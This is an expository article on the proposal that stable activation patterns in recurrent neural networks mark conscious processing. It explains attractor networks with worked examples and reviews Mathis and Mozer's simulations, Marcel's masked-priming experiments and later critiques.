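# Stability of activation patterns as a proposed computational correlate of consciousness

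## Stable states in recurrent networks

Most of what the brain does is unconscious. Someone who recognises a friend across the street is aware of the friend, but not of the processing that led from the light on the retina to the recognition. Researchers who study consciousness therefore look for a property that distinguishes conscious from unconscious processing. One proposal is that a mental content is conscious when the network of neurons carrying it settles into a stable pattern of activity, meaning one that lasts for a while. If the pattern is fleeting, the content stays unconscious, though it may still affect the person's later behaviour.

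The idea grew out of connectionism, the branch of cognitive science that models thought with networks of simple, neuron-like units. In *On the Computational Utility of Consciousness* (1995), Mathis and Mozer proposed that information enters awareness when it persists long enough in one of the brain's specialised networks. They did not address why awareness feels like anything. In *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience* (1999), O'Brien and Opie identified felt experience itself with stable patterns of activity in the brain's networks. Both claims depend on the meaning of "stable", which has an exact definition in the mathematics of networks and several looser ones elsewhere.

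### Units, weights and patterns

A unit is a simplified neuron. It has an activation, a number that roughly represents how fast a neuron is firing, and it affects other units through weighted connections. Activity in the sending unit pushes the receiving unit's activation up if the weight is positive and down if it is negative, and the size of the weight determines how strongly. A unit's input is the sum of the activations of all the units that send to it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. The network's activation pattern is the set of all its units' activations at one moment.

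In a feedforward network, activity passes once from input to output, so the output depends on the latest input. In a recurrent network, the connections form loops, so activity can keep changing or hold steady after the input has arrived. The cortex has many such loops. In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, Crick and Koch (1990) note that a forward pathway between two visual areas of the macaque monkey usually has a return pathway at least as strong.

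A recurrent network's state space has one axis for every unit, so each possible activation pattern is a single point in that space. As the activity changes, the point moves along a path called a trajectory. Some networks have points where the movement stops and to which the activity returns after a small disturbance. These are called point attractors. An attractor can also be a set of states, such as a loop that the activity travels repeatedly. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction, and the movement into the attractor is called settling.

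### A network of four units

A network of four units, each with an activation of +1 or −1, can store the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) if the weight between any two units is the product of their stored values. Units 1 and 2 have the same stored value, as do units 3 and 4, so the weight within each of these pairs is +1. The other four pairs have opposite values, so their weights are −1. No unit connects to itself. The units update one at a time, and each takes the value +1 if its input is positive and −1 if its input is negative.

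Now flip the first unit, so that the pattern becomes (−1, +1, −1, −1). The input to that unit is

(+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = +3,

which is positive, and at its next update the unit goes back to +1. The other three stay put. Unit 2 has an input of +1, units 3 and 4 have inputs of −1, and these match the values they already have. Whatever the order of updating, only the wrong unit changes.

A single number, the energy, keeps track of the whole process. Multiply the activations of each pair of units by the weight between them, add the results over all six pairs, and reverse the sign:

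E = −(w₁₂s₁s₂ + w₁₃s₁s₃ + w₁₄s₁s₄ + w₂₃s₂s₃ + w₂₄s₂s₄ + w₃₄s₃s₄),

where s is a unit's activation and w a weight. In the damaged pattern the three terms that contain unit 1 are each −1 and the other three are each +1, so the energy is 0. Once unit 1 is back in place all six terms are +1, and the energy is −6.

Whenever a unit flips to agree with its input, the energy drops by twice the size of that input (here, twice 3). A unit never flips the other way, so the energy never rises, and a network with finitely many states must eventually stop changing. The physicist John Hopfield gave this general result in 1982 for networks in which the weight between two units is the same in both directions and the units update one at a time. "Energy" is an analogy with physics and does not refer to the energy a brain uses.

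This network has sixteen possible patterns. The two with the lowest energy are the stored pattern and its mirror image (−1, −1, +1, +1), which was not deliberately stored. Eight patterns differ from one of these by a single unit, have an energy of 0, and lie in that pattern's basin. The remaining six, including (−1, −1, −1, −1), have an energy of +2. From any of these six, the network can reach either of the lowest-energy patterns, depending on which unit updates first.

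The notes *Rate-based Recurrent Networks* show that a larger network can store several patterns at once, provided there are few enough of them. Each pattern is an attractor, so the network turns slightly damaged copies of it back into the original. Connections between real neurons usually do not have equal weights in both directions, and without that symmetry the network's activity can no longer be described as a downhill slide in energy. The attractors remain, however, and *Memory and Attractor Dynamics*, a chapter of the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, notes that they are still a usable description even of more realistic models with spiking neurons.

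*Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, 1986) gives an example closer to perception. (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, their name for connectionist models.) It describes a network that interprets a Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that viewers see facing now one way and now the other. The network had sixteen units, eight for the corners of a left-facing cube and eight for those of a right-facing cube. Positive weights joined neighbouring corners in the same interpretation, and negative weights joined units whose interpretations could not both be true. The network started with every unit off and a weak input that favoured neither interpretation. It almost always settled into one of two of the 65,536 possible on-off patterns, with one group of eight fully on and the other fully off. With a stronger input,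 it occasionally settled into a third pattern, an impossible cube with two front faces. This pattern was also stable, which is a caution for proposals that tie consciousness to stability, because it shows that a network can settle into a state that makes no sense.

### Four meanings of "stable"

A theorist who calls a pattern stable may mean any of four things, and evidence that a pattern is stable in one sense is often no evidence that it is stable in the others.

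The simplest kind of stability is persistence, which means that the pattern changes little over a stated period. A claim of persistence is only as definite as that period, and Mathis and Mozer conceded that they had not yet settled how long is long enough. The four-unit network shows return after disturbance when it corrects a flipped unit, and the word "attractor" refers to this kind of stability. A response is reproducible if the same stimulus evokes similar patterns on repeated trials, however long each pattern lasts. A trajectory is robust if two runs that start from slightly different states stay close together throughout, even if the activity changes quickly.

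A network can hold a pattern without being able to restore it after a disturbance. Suppose four unconnected units each keep their last value. If they start at (+1, +1, −1, −1), they hold that pattern indefinitely. If the first unit is then flipped, they hold the new pattern indefinitely too, because nothing pulls the unit back. A network that can restore a pattern may also fail to hold it. Suppose the connected four-unit network receives an outside input that changes at every step and is strong enough to overrule the weights. No pattern lasts under this input, even though the network would repair its stored pattern if left alone. For this reason, Mathis and Mozer give two conditions that together ensure persistence: the network's output must be a point attractor, and its input must be steady enough to keep leading into the same basin.

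The Necker-cube network separates persistence from reproducibility. With the same drawing as input it settles on the left-facing cube in one run and on the right-facing cube in another, and in each run the pattern, once reached, holds. A feedforward network shown the same flickering film twice does the opposite. It goes through exactly the same series of patterns both times, and none of them outlasts a frame. (Show it a still picture and its output holds for as long as the picture does, so persistence by itself is no proof of settling either.)

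A single unit can show robustness without persistence. Suppose its activation at each step is half its previous value plus an input that alternates between −3 and +3. If it starts at +2, it alternates between −2 and +2. If it starts at 2.4, it goes to −1.8, then 2.1, and the gap between the two runs shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1. The activity keeps changing, but small initial differences die away. If a stimulus arrives at a random point in this cycle, the unit may be at +2 three steps later on one trial and at −2 on the next, so the response is robust but not reproducible. A pattern can also persist even though the path to it is not robust. If the units of the four-unit network update in numerical order, the network settles into the stored pattern from (−1, −1, −1, −1) but into the mirror image from (−1, −1, +1, −1), a starting state that differs in only one unit.

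The proposal primarily links consciousness to activity patterns that persist, and Mathis and Mozer add attractors as the mechanism. If an experiment finds that consciously perceived pictures evoke more similar activity from trial to trial, it has measured reproducibility. That finding fits the proposal, but it doesn't show whether the activity lasted or how it would respond to a perturbation.

### Comparing conscious and unconscious processing

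Testing such a proposal requires cases in which awareness varies and as little else as possible does. Experimenters usually present the same stimulus many times, at a strength where the subject reports seeing it on only some trials. The stimulus may be a very faint picture, or one masked by a second picture shown shortly afterward. The experimenters then sort the recordings of brain activity into seen and unseen trials and look for a difference. Because the stimulus was the same, it cannot by itself explain any difference they find. The difference still may not be a mark of awareness, because the subject may have been more alert on the seen trials to begin with, and seeing something triggers further events, such as a decision and a key press, that also affect the recording.

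Binocular rivalry is a related method that doesn't need faint stimuli. Each eye receives a different, constant image, and the person sees the two images alternately. Crick and Koch describe work by John Allman and his colleagues in which a monkey viewed a horizontal grating with one eye and a vertical grating with the other. People shown such images report a switch every second or so, and monkeys trained to signal the change by pressing keys gave fairly similar results. Most neurons in the first visual area of the cortex kept responding to the unchanging input, while the firing of some others tended to change with what the monkey apparently saw.

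Stability is also difficult to measure in the brain. Cleeremans and Haynes point out in *Correlating Consciousness* that the signal from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks oxygen in the blood, lags behind neural activity by seconds. This makes it poorly suited to detecting a pattern that may last a third of a second. Recordings of the brain's electric and magnetic fields from outside the skull are fast enough, but they combine the activity of large populations of neurons. The combined signal can therefore be steady even if the underlying pattern is changing.

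Such comparisons aim to find a correlate of consciousness, which can be neural or computational. The philosopher David Chalmers defines a neural correlate as a minimal neural system whose states map onto states of consciousness, such that a given state of the system is sufficient, under specified conditions, for the corresponding conscious state. Rhythmic firing in the cortex at around 40 cycles a second is a well-known candidate. A computational correlate is a property of information processing that distinguishes conscious from unconscious processing, regardless of the physical system that carries it out. Cleeremans (2005), in *Computational correlates of consciousness*, includes the stability of a representation over time among the proposed computational correlates. Mathis and Mozer had already used the term for their own theory in *Conscious and Unconscious Perception* (1996).

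A computational correlate of consciousness need not match a single neural correlate, because one computational property can have many physical causes. Crick and Koch list three mechanisms that might hold information in the brain for a short time. A neuron may keep firing because of its own biophysics, or because a loop of other neurons keeps exciting it. Or the strength of some synapses, the contacts between neurons, may change for a few seconds. Either kind of continued firing could make an activation pattern persist, but the synaptic change could keep a content in memory without any lasting pattern of firing. On a stability theory, such a content would be stored but unconscious until it produced a stable pattern again.

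It is also unclear which kind of consciousness stable patterns would correlate with. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. A content is access-conscious if the person can report it, reason with it and use it to guide action. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience feels like, such as smelling a particular scent or being in pain. The two usually occur together, and whether one can occur without the other is disputed. Experimenters sort trials into seen and unseen by the subject's report, which is direct evidence only of access. This is not a serious problem for Mathis and Mozer, who wanted to explain the mechanisms of awareness and doubted that science could reach the felt qualities. But O'Brien and Opie make a claim about felt experience, so even if stable patterns matched reports perfectly, they would still have to infer what people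 feel from what people can say. A perfect match also wouldn't show that stable patterns are experiences, since two things can occur together without being the same thing.

### Precursors, 1986 to 1990

Rumelhart and colleagues supposed, "for the sake of concreteness", that the activity of a large subset of a network's units, averaged over a few hundred milliseconds, determines what a person is conscious of. None of their later arguments depended on this assumption. They roughly estimated that the network takes a few tenths of a second to settle and then stays in much the same state for about half a second. The settled states therefore make up most of the average, so on this account consciousness is a sequence of interpretations, each one a stable state.

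This account does not strictly require stability. When settling is slow, the average covers a changing series of patterns, and Rumelhart and colleagues expected the person to have an unclear impression. O'Brien and Opie later gave this as a reason for saying that Rumelhart and colleagues had not identified consciousness with stable activity. The two views could in principle be tested against each other. A vague experience should accompany a half-settled network if Rumelhart and colleagues are right, and no experience should accompany it if only stable patterns are conscious.

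They also saw a difficulty for any account based on point attractors. A network with constant input settles and stays there, so a person in unchanging surroundings should have an unchanging experience, a conclusion they called "obviously" incorrect. Part of their answer was that people's actions change the input, which sends the network to a new state. Another part was an internal model of the world that could supply its own inputs. Neither easily explains the Necker cube, which flips even when a viewer simply stares at the drawing. Their cube network does not flip once it has settled. They said they did not offer it as a serious account of the phenomenon, and a theory that did would need some further process, perhaps fatigue in the active units, to push the activity out of its basin.

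Paul Smolensky (1988), a co-author of the 1986 chapter, stated this connection as an explicit hypothesis. He proposed that the contents of consciousness reflect only those parts of an activity pattern that extend over large regions of the network and stay stable for relatively long periods. He considered this condition necessary but not sufficient, and did not specify how long that period must be.

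Smolensky used the hypothesis to explain why people stop being conscious of the rules they have mastered. A beginner who follows a verbal rule has to keep it in memory while carrying it out, so the pattern that represents the rule must hold for some time. With practice, the weights change until the input produces the right response directly, before the slower process of retrieving and interpreting the rule begins, and no comparably stable pattern forms. This explanation is attractive but untested in the form he gave it. Practice also changes more than how long patterns last, including how much attention the task demands.

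Crick and Koch came to the subject from neuroscience, and their theory gives lasting activity a different role. They mainly wanted to explain how the brain combines an object's colour, shape and movement when different areas process each of them. They proposed that attention makes the relevant neurons fire in near-synchrony, at 40 to 70 cycles a second, and that these oscillations then activate a short-term memory that lasts for seconds. The memory is the lasting element, while the oscillation rises and falls every 25 milliseconds or so. If anything about the oscillation is stable, it is which neurons fire together, not the momentary pattern.

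Mathis and Mozer listed Crick and Koch, along with Smolensky and Rumelhart and colleagues, among the theorists whose views were consistent with their persistence hypothesis, but Crick and Koch's views fit it only loosely. Crick and Koch very tentatively allowed for a second form of awareness, which they called "fleeting" and linked to a sensory memory that decays in perhaps half a second or less. If it exists, much of visual experience rests on very brief activity. They also cited recordings from monkeys that had to remember features of a picture, in which about 15 per cent of the neurons in a high-level visual area kept firing for ten seconds or more after the picture had gone. They did not conclude that the content stayed conscious throughout, and observed that a person can remember a task without being vividly conscious of it all the time.

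## Mathis and Mozer's 1995 simulations of what settling is good for

If only settled states are conscious, awareness takes time, because settling is slower than passing activity straight from input to output. In their 1995 paper, Mathis and Mozer ran three small simulations to see what a network gains from the extra time.

### Modules with two stages

Mathis and Mozer's model divides the mind into specialised modules that, for example, recognise written words, work out where objects are or plan movements. In each module, a fast mapping turns the input into a rough output, and a slower cleanup then moves this output to a nearby well-formed state. They treat the mapping as feedforward. The neurons responsible for it may still be connected in loops, but any gradual refinement at this stage plays no part in the theory.

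An output is well formed if other modules can interpret it or, in a module that controls movement, if it corresponds to a sensible action. Mozer, Mathis and colleagues give the example of reading in *An Information Flow Perspective on Access Consciousness* (2004), where a well-formed output is a string of letters that follows the rules of English spelling. If the mapping produces something between "dog" and "dqg", cleanup turns it into "dog". This happens even if the word on the page was "dig" and the mapping was wrong, because the cleanup stage has no information about which output best fits the input.

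Mathis and Mozer connect consciousness with cleanup because earlier studies suggested that the contents of consciousness tend to be coherent. The Necker cube, for instance, never looks like a blend of its two interpretations. They hold that any module's output can become conscious by persisting, while theorists such as Bernard Baars hold that a content must reach one particular system to do so.

Mozer and colleagues accept that, without a central system, a person could be conscious of several things at once, for example through stable patterns in the modules for touch and vision. They think people seem to be aware of only one thing at a time partly because we equate awareness with what we can put into words, and we can only say one thing at a time. Deciding what counts as a module is a harder problem. A circuit that keeps the body upright may hold a steady pattern for minutes without the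 person being aware of it, so Mathis and Mozer need a principled reason to exclude it. They conceded that their theory could not be rigorously tested until someone had identified the modules from the brain's anatomy and physiology.

If the input is steady, a module's output persists once it has reached a point attractor. How fast it gets there depends on the rule that updates the module's units:

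a_i(t) = τ f(Σ_j w_ij a_j(t−1)) + (1 − τ) a_i(t−1).

Here a_i(t) is the activation of unit i at time step t, and w_ij is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i. The function f is an S-shaped curve that maps the unit's total input to a value between 0 and 1. The time constant τ is also between 0 and 1, so the new activation is a weighted average of the value the input alone would produce and the unit's previous activation.

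With τ = 1, a unit responds fully in one step. With τ = 0.1, a unit that starts at 0 and whose input makes f equal to 1 goes to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and takes 22 steps to pass 0.9. When the network is at rest, the old and new activations are equal, so the equation reduces to a_i = f(Σ_j w_ij a_j), which doesn't contain τ. The time constant therefore affects how quickly the network settles but not the patterns in which it can come to rest.

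### Adding 48 and 62

For the first simulation, Mathis and Mozer trained a single module to add two-digit numbers in three steps. They chose addition because it is an easily understood task with several steps, though they did not believe that the brain has an addition module. The module's input consists of nine pools of units. Four represent the digits of the problem, and the other five represent the solution so far (three result digits and two carries). Each digit has its own unit within a pool, and a pool with no active unit means "don't know". The output is an updated solution, which the network copies back to the input.

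For 48 + 62, the solution goes through these states:

| | Left carry | Right carry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ? | ? | ? ? ? |
| After step 1 | ? | 1 | ? ? 0 |
| After step 2 | 1 | 1 | ? 1 0 |
| After step 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 1 0 |

In the first step, 8 + 2 gives 0 with 1 to carry. In the second, 4 + 6 + 1 gives 1 with 1 to carry. In the third, the carried 1 becomes the leading digit of 110.

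A solution is well formed if each pool has at most one active unit. Mathis and Mozer set the cleanup weights by hand so that the units in a pool suppress one another until one or none remains active. If each of the five solution pools had ten units, there would be 11⁵ = 161,051 well-formed states among 2⁵⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about one in seven billion. Only the four in the table are part of working out 48 + 62. Cleanup can therefore only remove outputs that make no sense as a solution to any problem, and it cannot do the addition.

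Mathis and Mozer trained networks on a fraction of the possible problems (between 10 and 50 per cent, in the graph that Mozer and colleagues later reproduced) and tested them on new ones. The networks with cleanup solved a higher percentage of the new problems at every training set size. The advantage was in what training achieved in practice, since a network without cleanup could in principle have learned to solve them all.

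To see why cleanup helps, suppose that after step 1 the unit for 0 in the last result pool has an activation of 0.7 and the unit for 9 has 0.3. Cleanup changes these to 1 and 0, so step 2 starts from a clear 0. Without cleanup, the mixture goes back into the network as input, and the error may grow with each step. If the unit for 9 had been more active, cleanup would have produced a clear but wrong 9. The better scores indicate that the mapping's errors were often small enough to leave its output in the right basin.

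Each intermediate solution persisted for a while before the next replaced it. Rumelhart and colleagues had worried that a network with point attractors would settle once and then stay there. This network leaves each stable state because its output changes its input. Mathis and Mozer compared the sequence to a person's experience of doing the sum, in which the person is conscious of the result of each step but not of the process that produces it. That resemblance is weak evidence for the theory because they had trained the network on exactly these three steps.

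### Choosing between two sequences

The second simulation concerns choices between equally reasonable actions, such as ordering macaroni or a sandwich for lunch. Mathis and Mozer trained a module to produce the sequences ABCD and AEFG, where each letter stands for a different activation pattern. When they presented A, the mapping partly activated both B and E, since each had followed A in training. With cleanup, the mixture became B, and the module went on to C and D. Without cleanup, the two sequences blended and the pattern degenerated.

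Mathis and Mozer left out any context that might favour either B or E, and treated both sequences as correct. Cleanup helped because either sequence was better than a mixture. They expected cleanup to be useful in more realistic cases too, because context usually leaves several options partly active unless the situation is very familiar.

The benefit in the first two simulations comes from making the output well formed, so they give little reason to want outputs that persist. A network could also correct a blurred digit or choose between B and E in a single step, by turning the most active unit in each pool fully on and the others off, and leaving a pool blank if all its units were nearly inactive.

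### Moving a second module

The third simulation varied persistence. Mathis and Mozer fed the output of module A into module B. Each module had ten attractors, and B's mapping matched them one to one, so A's second state tended to push B into its own second state. B started in its first state. It switched when they held A in its second state for 50 time steps, but not when they held it there for 30. B also stayed in its first state when they held A in a mixture of its second and third states. They concluded that a state must be both well formed and persistent to move another module to a new state.

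B resists brief inputs because its own attractor pulls it back. As a simplified illustration, suppose that τ is 0.05, that A's output drives B's second unit at full strength, and that B switches once this unit passes 0.85. The unit reaches about 0.79 after 30 steps and 0.92 after 50, so only the longer input makes B switch. With τ = 0.1, the unit would pass 0.85 after 19 steps, so the 30-step input would also make B switch.

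The simulation does not indicate how long a conscious state must last, because its time steps do not correspond to any particular number of milliseconds and the threshold depends on B's settings as well as on A's output. Mathis and Mozer said that once they had chosen a duration to explain one set of data, they would have to keep it for later data. Without that rule, they could adjust the duration to fit almost any result.

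In later simulations, Mozer and colleagues found that the importance of a persistent state depends heavily on the receiving module. They compared the time the first module took to stabilise with the time the second took to produce a correct response. With 200 possible responses, each additional cycle before the first module stabilised was associated with a delay of about 0.91 cycles in the response. With only two, the delay was 0.10 cycles. A persistent state is thus important for a fine discrimination but hardly matters for a simple choice, and a well-practised response doesn't have to wait for one either.

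### Learned attractors and more realistic neurons

Mathis and Mozer specified the well-formed states in advance, which they acknowledged made the tasks easier. They suggested that a cleanup network could instead learn these states by practising on the ones it encountered. But Zemel and Mozer, in *A generative model for attractor dynamics*, called it "notoriously tricky" to give a network a chosen set of attractors, because training often also creates unwanted ones. The impossible cube in the Necker-cube network is an example of an unwanted attractor.

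Mozer, Kazakov and Lindsey (2018), in *State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks*, found a way to learn useful attractors. Their recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, and a cleanup network corrects its internal state after each item. They trained the cleanup network to recover internal states that the recurrent network had produced from noisy copies of those states, so the attractors came from the recurrent network's experience with the task.

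In one test, the network had to report whether a string of ten binary digits contained an odd number of 1s. After training on 256 of the 1,024 possible strings, it did better on the other 768 than both an ordinary recurrent network and a network with the same cleanup circuit but no noise training. In a test of recognising symmetrical strings of symbols, the noise training reduced errors by as much as 70 per cent. But when the task was to recognise strings that followed an artificial grammar, the network with the cleanup circuit but no noise training did worse than the ordinary one. Settling therefore helps only when the attractors are states that the task needs.

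St. Clair and Noelle (2010), in *A Biologically Plausible Account of the Computational Utility of Consciousness*, examined whether circuits like those in the cortex would settle in the way the theory requires. Using Leabra, a modelling framework that follows biological constraints more closely, they modelled an experiment on ambiguous words that Mathis and Mozer had simulated in 1996. In that experiment, a consciously seen word made it easier to recognise words related to the meaning that fitted the context, while an unseen one helped with words related to either meaning. St. Clair and Noelle did not repeat the three simulations from 1995.

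St. Clair and Noelle found that the necessary attractors arose from the balance between excitatory connections, which increase activity in other neurons, and inhibitory ones, which reduce it. Because no one had to wire the attractors in by hand, it is more plausible that the cortex settles as Mathis and Mozer supposed. The finding is not evidence that the settled states are conscious, because St. Clair and Noelle also assumed that part of the theory.

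### From useful cleanup to useful consciousness

Mathis and Mozer's case for the usefulness of consciousness is conditional. If awareness requires cleanup and the persistent states it produces, then showing what cleanup is good for also shows what the mechanism behind awareness is good for. They asked the reader to accept the premise about awareness for the sake of argument and left its defence to later work. The improved performance on addition cannot support this premise, because someone who thinks awareness has nothing to do with persistence can accept the same result.

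Even if the assumption is true, something that accompanies a useful mechanism may not be useful itself. A heart makes a sound as it pumps, but the sound doesn't help move the blood. Awareness might similarly accompany settling without contributing anything. Mathis and Mozer could reply that being aware of something consists in having a persistent, well-formed state with the right influence on other processes, so neither awareness nor its mechanism can exist without the other. This reply is reasonable for access consciousness, but it doesn't cover felt experience, which they had set aside.

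Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, warned against confusing felt experience with access consciousness. One of his examples is blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can often guess correctly what is there. They do not spontaneously use this information to guide their actions. Block points out that they lack both experience of the stimulus and access consciousness of it. The missing access may explain the whole deficit, so the deficit does not show that using the information requires felt experience. Citing the addition network as evidence that feelings are useful would be the same mistake. Mozer later said that his account was about access consciousness.

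The third simulation gives some independent support for a link between persistence and access consciousness. A content is access-conscious partly because it can affect processes such as speech, and in the simulation only a persistent, well-formed state affected the second module enough to make it switch. But making one other module switch is much less than being available for reasoning and report. The simulation also does not establish that conscious states have this kind of influence in people. In 1996 Mathis and Mozer acknowledged that there was still no strong experimental test of whether conscious states affect later processing or merely read out its results.

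Mathis and Mozer add another condition at the end of the 1995 paper: a conscious state must not start an overlearned process, one that practice has made automatic. This allows for cases like an experienced driver who follows a bend without noticing it. None of the simulations tests the condition, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that any module's output becomes conscious simply by persisting. If two people had the same pattern for the same length of time, but one had practised the response until it was automatic, only the other would be conscious of the pattern.

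Mozer and colleagues later proposed an explanation that does not need the extra condition. Practice makes each module faster, so the intermediate states become too brief to be conscious, although the person still goes through them. Smolensky had proposed instead that practice creates a direct route that bypasses the intermediate steps. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations. Mozer and colleagues give the example of someone who uses the English word "door" to remember that "doronico" means leopard. With practice, the learner may stop being aware of "door". If the learner still goes through that step, it should leave some trace, such as quicker recognition of "door" shortly afterward, whereas a direct route should leave no such trace.

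## Mathis and Mozer's 1996 model of priming and masking

In 1995 Mathis and Mozer assumed that persistent states are the conscious ones. A year later they tried to support this assumption by simulating three experiments on visual perception. The first concerns priming, in which one stimulus changes how quickly a person responds to a later one. The second involves a flash of light that people respond to without seeing, and the third involves hurried guesses at a word that is hard to read. They measure stability in the model as persistence, although they also hold that only attractors can become conscious.

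### The attractor network

Each module still has a fast mapping followed by a slower cleanup, but the cleanup network now has a separate unit for every well-formed state. These attractor units act on a layer of state units, whose activations lie between −1 and +1 and make up the module's output. An attractor unit is most active when the output is close to its own state, and it then pulls the output closer to that state.

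Mozer and colleagues later wrote the rule for an attractor unit as follows:

g_j(t) = exp(−‖s(t) − μ_j‖² / β_j), and a_j(t) = g_j(t) / Σ_k g_k(t).

Here s(t) is the activation pattern of the state units, μ_j is the pattern that attractor unit j stands for, and ‖s(t) − μ_j‖ is the distance between the two in state space. The width β_j determines how far away the unit can be and still respond. The second formula scales the activities so that they add up to 1. Each state unit then takes the value

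s_i(t) = h(s_i(t−1) + ω_ext e_i(t) + ω_attr Σ_j a_j(t−1) μ_ji + noise),

where e_i is the input from the mapping, the two ω terms set the strength of the input and of the attractors, and h keeps the result between −1 and +1. The 1996 version differs in some details. It does not scale the attractor units' activities, for example, and its noise comes from dropping parts of the input at random.

Suppose a network has one state unit, with attractors at −1 and +1, both of width 1, ω_attr = 0.1, and no input or noise. If the unit is at 0.2, the attractor units' activities are 0.69 for +1 and 0.31 for −1, so the next value is 0.2 + 0.1 × (0.69 − 0.31) = 0.238. At 0.238, the activities are 0.72 and 0.28, so the next step is slightly larger. The difference between the activities keeps growing until the state unit reaches +1 and stays there.

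The network also has a rest state, in which every state unit is at 0, that represents the absence of meaningful input. Each simulation starts in this state, and the network returns to it if the input is too brief.

### The stability score

Mathis and Mozer measure stability by how slowly the state has been moving, with more weight on recent steps:

stability(T) = Σ λ^(T−t) exp(−‖s(t) − s(t−1)‖), summed from t = 0 to T.

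The speed of a step is the distance between successive states. A step with no movement adds 1 to the score, and a fast step adds almost nothing. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the contributions of old steps fade. When the score exceeds a threshold, the state has stabilised and, on Mathis and Mozer's theory, its content is conscious.

With λ = 0.5, the last four steps have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, counting back from the latest. The table gives the scores for two invented sequences of a single state unit.

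| | Successive states | Step sizes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.05, 0.05, 0 | 1.83 |
| Fast | 0, 0.8, −0.2, 0.7, −0.3 | 0.8, 1, 0.9, 1 | 0.72 |

For the slow sequence the sum is 1 + 0.5(0.951) + 0.25(0.951) + 0.125(0.905). The score can never exceed 2 with this λ, so with a threshold of 1.8 only the slow sequence would count as stable. If the fast sequence then stopped changing, its score would rise to 1.36, 1.68 and 1.84 over the next three steps. It would pass the threshold only at the third step, so a briefer pause would not be enough.

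The 1996 paper gives no values for λ or the threshold, and a threshold that suits one module may not suit another. If every unit changes by 0.1 in one step, the speed is 0.1 in a module with one state unit but about 0.71 in a module with fifty, because the distance combines the changes across all units. The step then contributes 0.90 to the score in the small module and 0.49 in the large one.

The rest state is a greater difficulty, because a network's activation doesn't change at rest and so gets the highest possible stability score. Mathis and Mozer exclude it by counting only stable states other than rest as conscious. This makes sense for a state that represents "no input", but it means that even in their model stability isn't sufficient for consciousness, and what the state represents also matters.

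### Ambiguous words

The psychologist Anthony Marcel published the first of the three experiments in 1980. His subjects saw three words in a row and had to decide whether the last one, the target, was a real word. The middle word, the prime, was ambiguous, like "palm" in Mozer and colleagues' example. In the congruent condition, the first word and the target fit the same meaning of the prime (leaf, palm, tree), and in the incongruent condition they fit different meanings (hand, palm, tree). In the unassociated condition, neither was related to the prime (hand, race, tree). The prime either stayed on the screen for 500 milliseconds or appeared for about 10 milliseconds, followed by a mask that prevented awareness of it.

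| | Congruent | Incongruent | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, prime seen | 499 ms | 547 ms | 541 ms |
| Model, prime seen | 44.6 cycles | 47.9 cycles | 48.0 cycles |
| People, prime masked | 511 ms | 520 ms | 548 ms |
| Model, prime masked | 46.0 cycles | 46.8 cycles | 47.9 cycles |

When people saw the prime, they answered 42 milliseconds faster in the congruent condition than in the unassociated one, but no faster in the incongruent condition. When the mask hid the prime, they answered faster in both conditions, by 37 milliseconds in the congruent and 28 in the incongruent. A seen word seemed to activate only the meaning that fits its context, while an unseen word seemed to activate both meanings.

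Mathis and Mozer simulated only the attractor network of a module that turns written words into meanings. The network had twenty attractors in four groups of five, each a pattern over fifty state units. Patterns in the same group stood for related meanings and agreed on 48 units, while unrelated patterns agreed on 25. An ambiguous word produces an input between two attractors, and the network selects a meaning by settling into one of them. For a masked prime, Mathis and Mozer removed the input after five cycles, and the network always returned to rest.

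Priming occurs because the model widens attractors that the activity has come close to, which makes the network settle into them faster next time. "Leaf" widens the attractors for related meanings, including the tree sense of "palm", so the network settles on that sense if "palm" is then seen. To decide how much to widen each attractor, Mathis and Mozer add up how close the state came to it over the whole run and divide by the total for all attractors. Suppose that, with all other attractors ignored, the sums for a seen prime are 9 for the selected meaning and 1 for the other. The selected meaning then receives 90 per cent of the widening. With a masked prime, the state starts to move towards both meanings and then turns back, so the sums might be 0.5 and 0.4. The two meanings would then receive 56 and 44 per cent, so both would be primed.

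Mathis and Mozer introduced the division by the total so that long exposures would not produce unlimited priming. As a result, however, five cycles of input produce as much strengthening as a complete run. Without the division, the masked prime in this example would produce less than a tenth as much strengthening as the seen prime.

The model reproduces which conditions are faster but not the size of the differences. In people, a masked congruent prime gave 88 per cent of the speed advantage that a seen one gave. The figure was 56 per cent in the model and 48 per cent in the version that Mozer and colleagues ran later.

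Mathis and Mozer use the stability score only to label some runs as conscious. It does not affect the priming, which depends on how close the state came to each attractor. As with the addition network, one can therefore accept the explanation without linking awareness to stability. Marcel's data show that awareness and the selection of one meaning occur together. Mathis and Mozer make the stronger claim that selection must come first, because the state cannot stabilise while still between two meanings.

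### Marcel's finding since 1996

Mathis and Mozer also predicted that a stronger context should reduce priming of the meaning that doesn't fit it, even when the prime is unseen. If the context strengthened the fitting meaning enough, a masked prime would activate almost nothing else. Nobody had yet tested this prediction.

Rohaut, Alario and colleagues (2016), in *Unconscious semantic processing of polysemous words is not automatic*, returned to Marcel's design with stricter methods, again using ambiguous (polysemous) words, which have several meanings. They measured how visible the primes were using both subjects' reports and objective tests, and recorded the brain's electrical responses as well as reaction times. In their first experiment, 32 French speakers saw masked primes for 33 milliseconds. No subject saw the same ambiguous words both masked and unmasked, because a subject who has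 already responded to a visible word may later react to it from habit, without processing its meaning.

They found that context influenced seen and masked primes similarly. Masked words primed their targets, but the priming depended strongly on whether the context fitted. This contradicts Marcel's conclusion that an unseen word activates its meanings regardless of context. His other finding, that context selects the meaning of a visible ambiguous word, is more secure because several studies have confirmed it.

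This result agrees with the direction of Mathis and Mozer's prediction, but fully testing it as they described would require varying the strength of the context by degrees. The model is also flexible enough to produce masked priming of both meanings, as Marcel reported, or of only one, depending on how strong one assumes the context to be. Unless researchers measure the strength of the context independently, neither outcome is strong evidence for or against the model.

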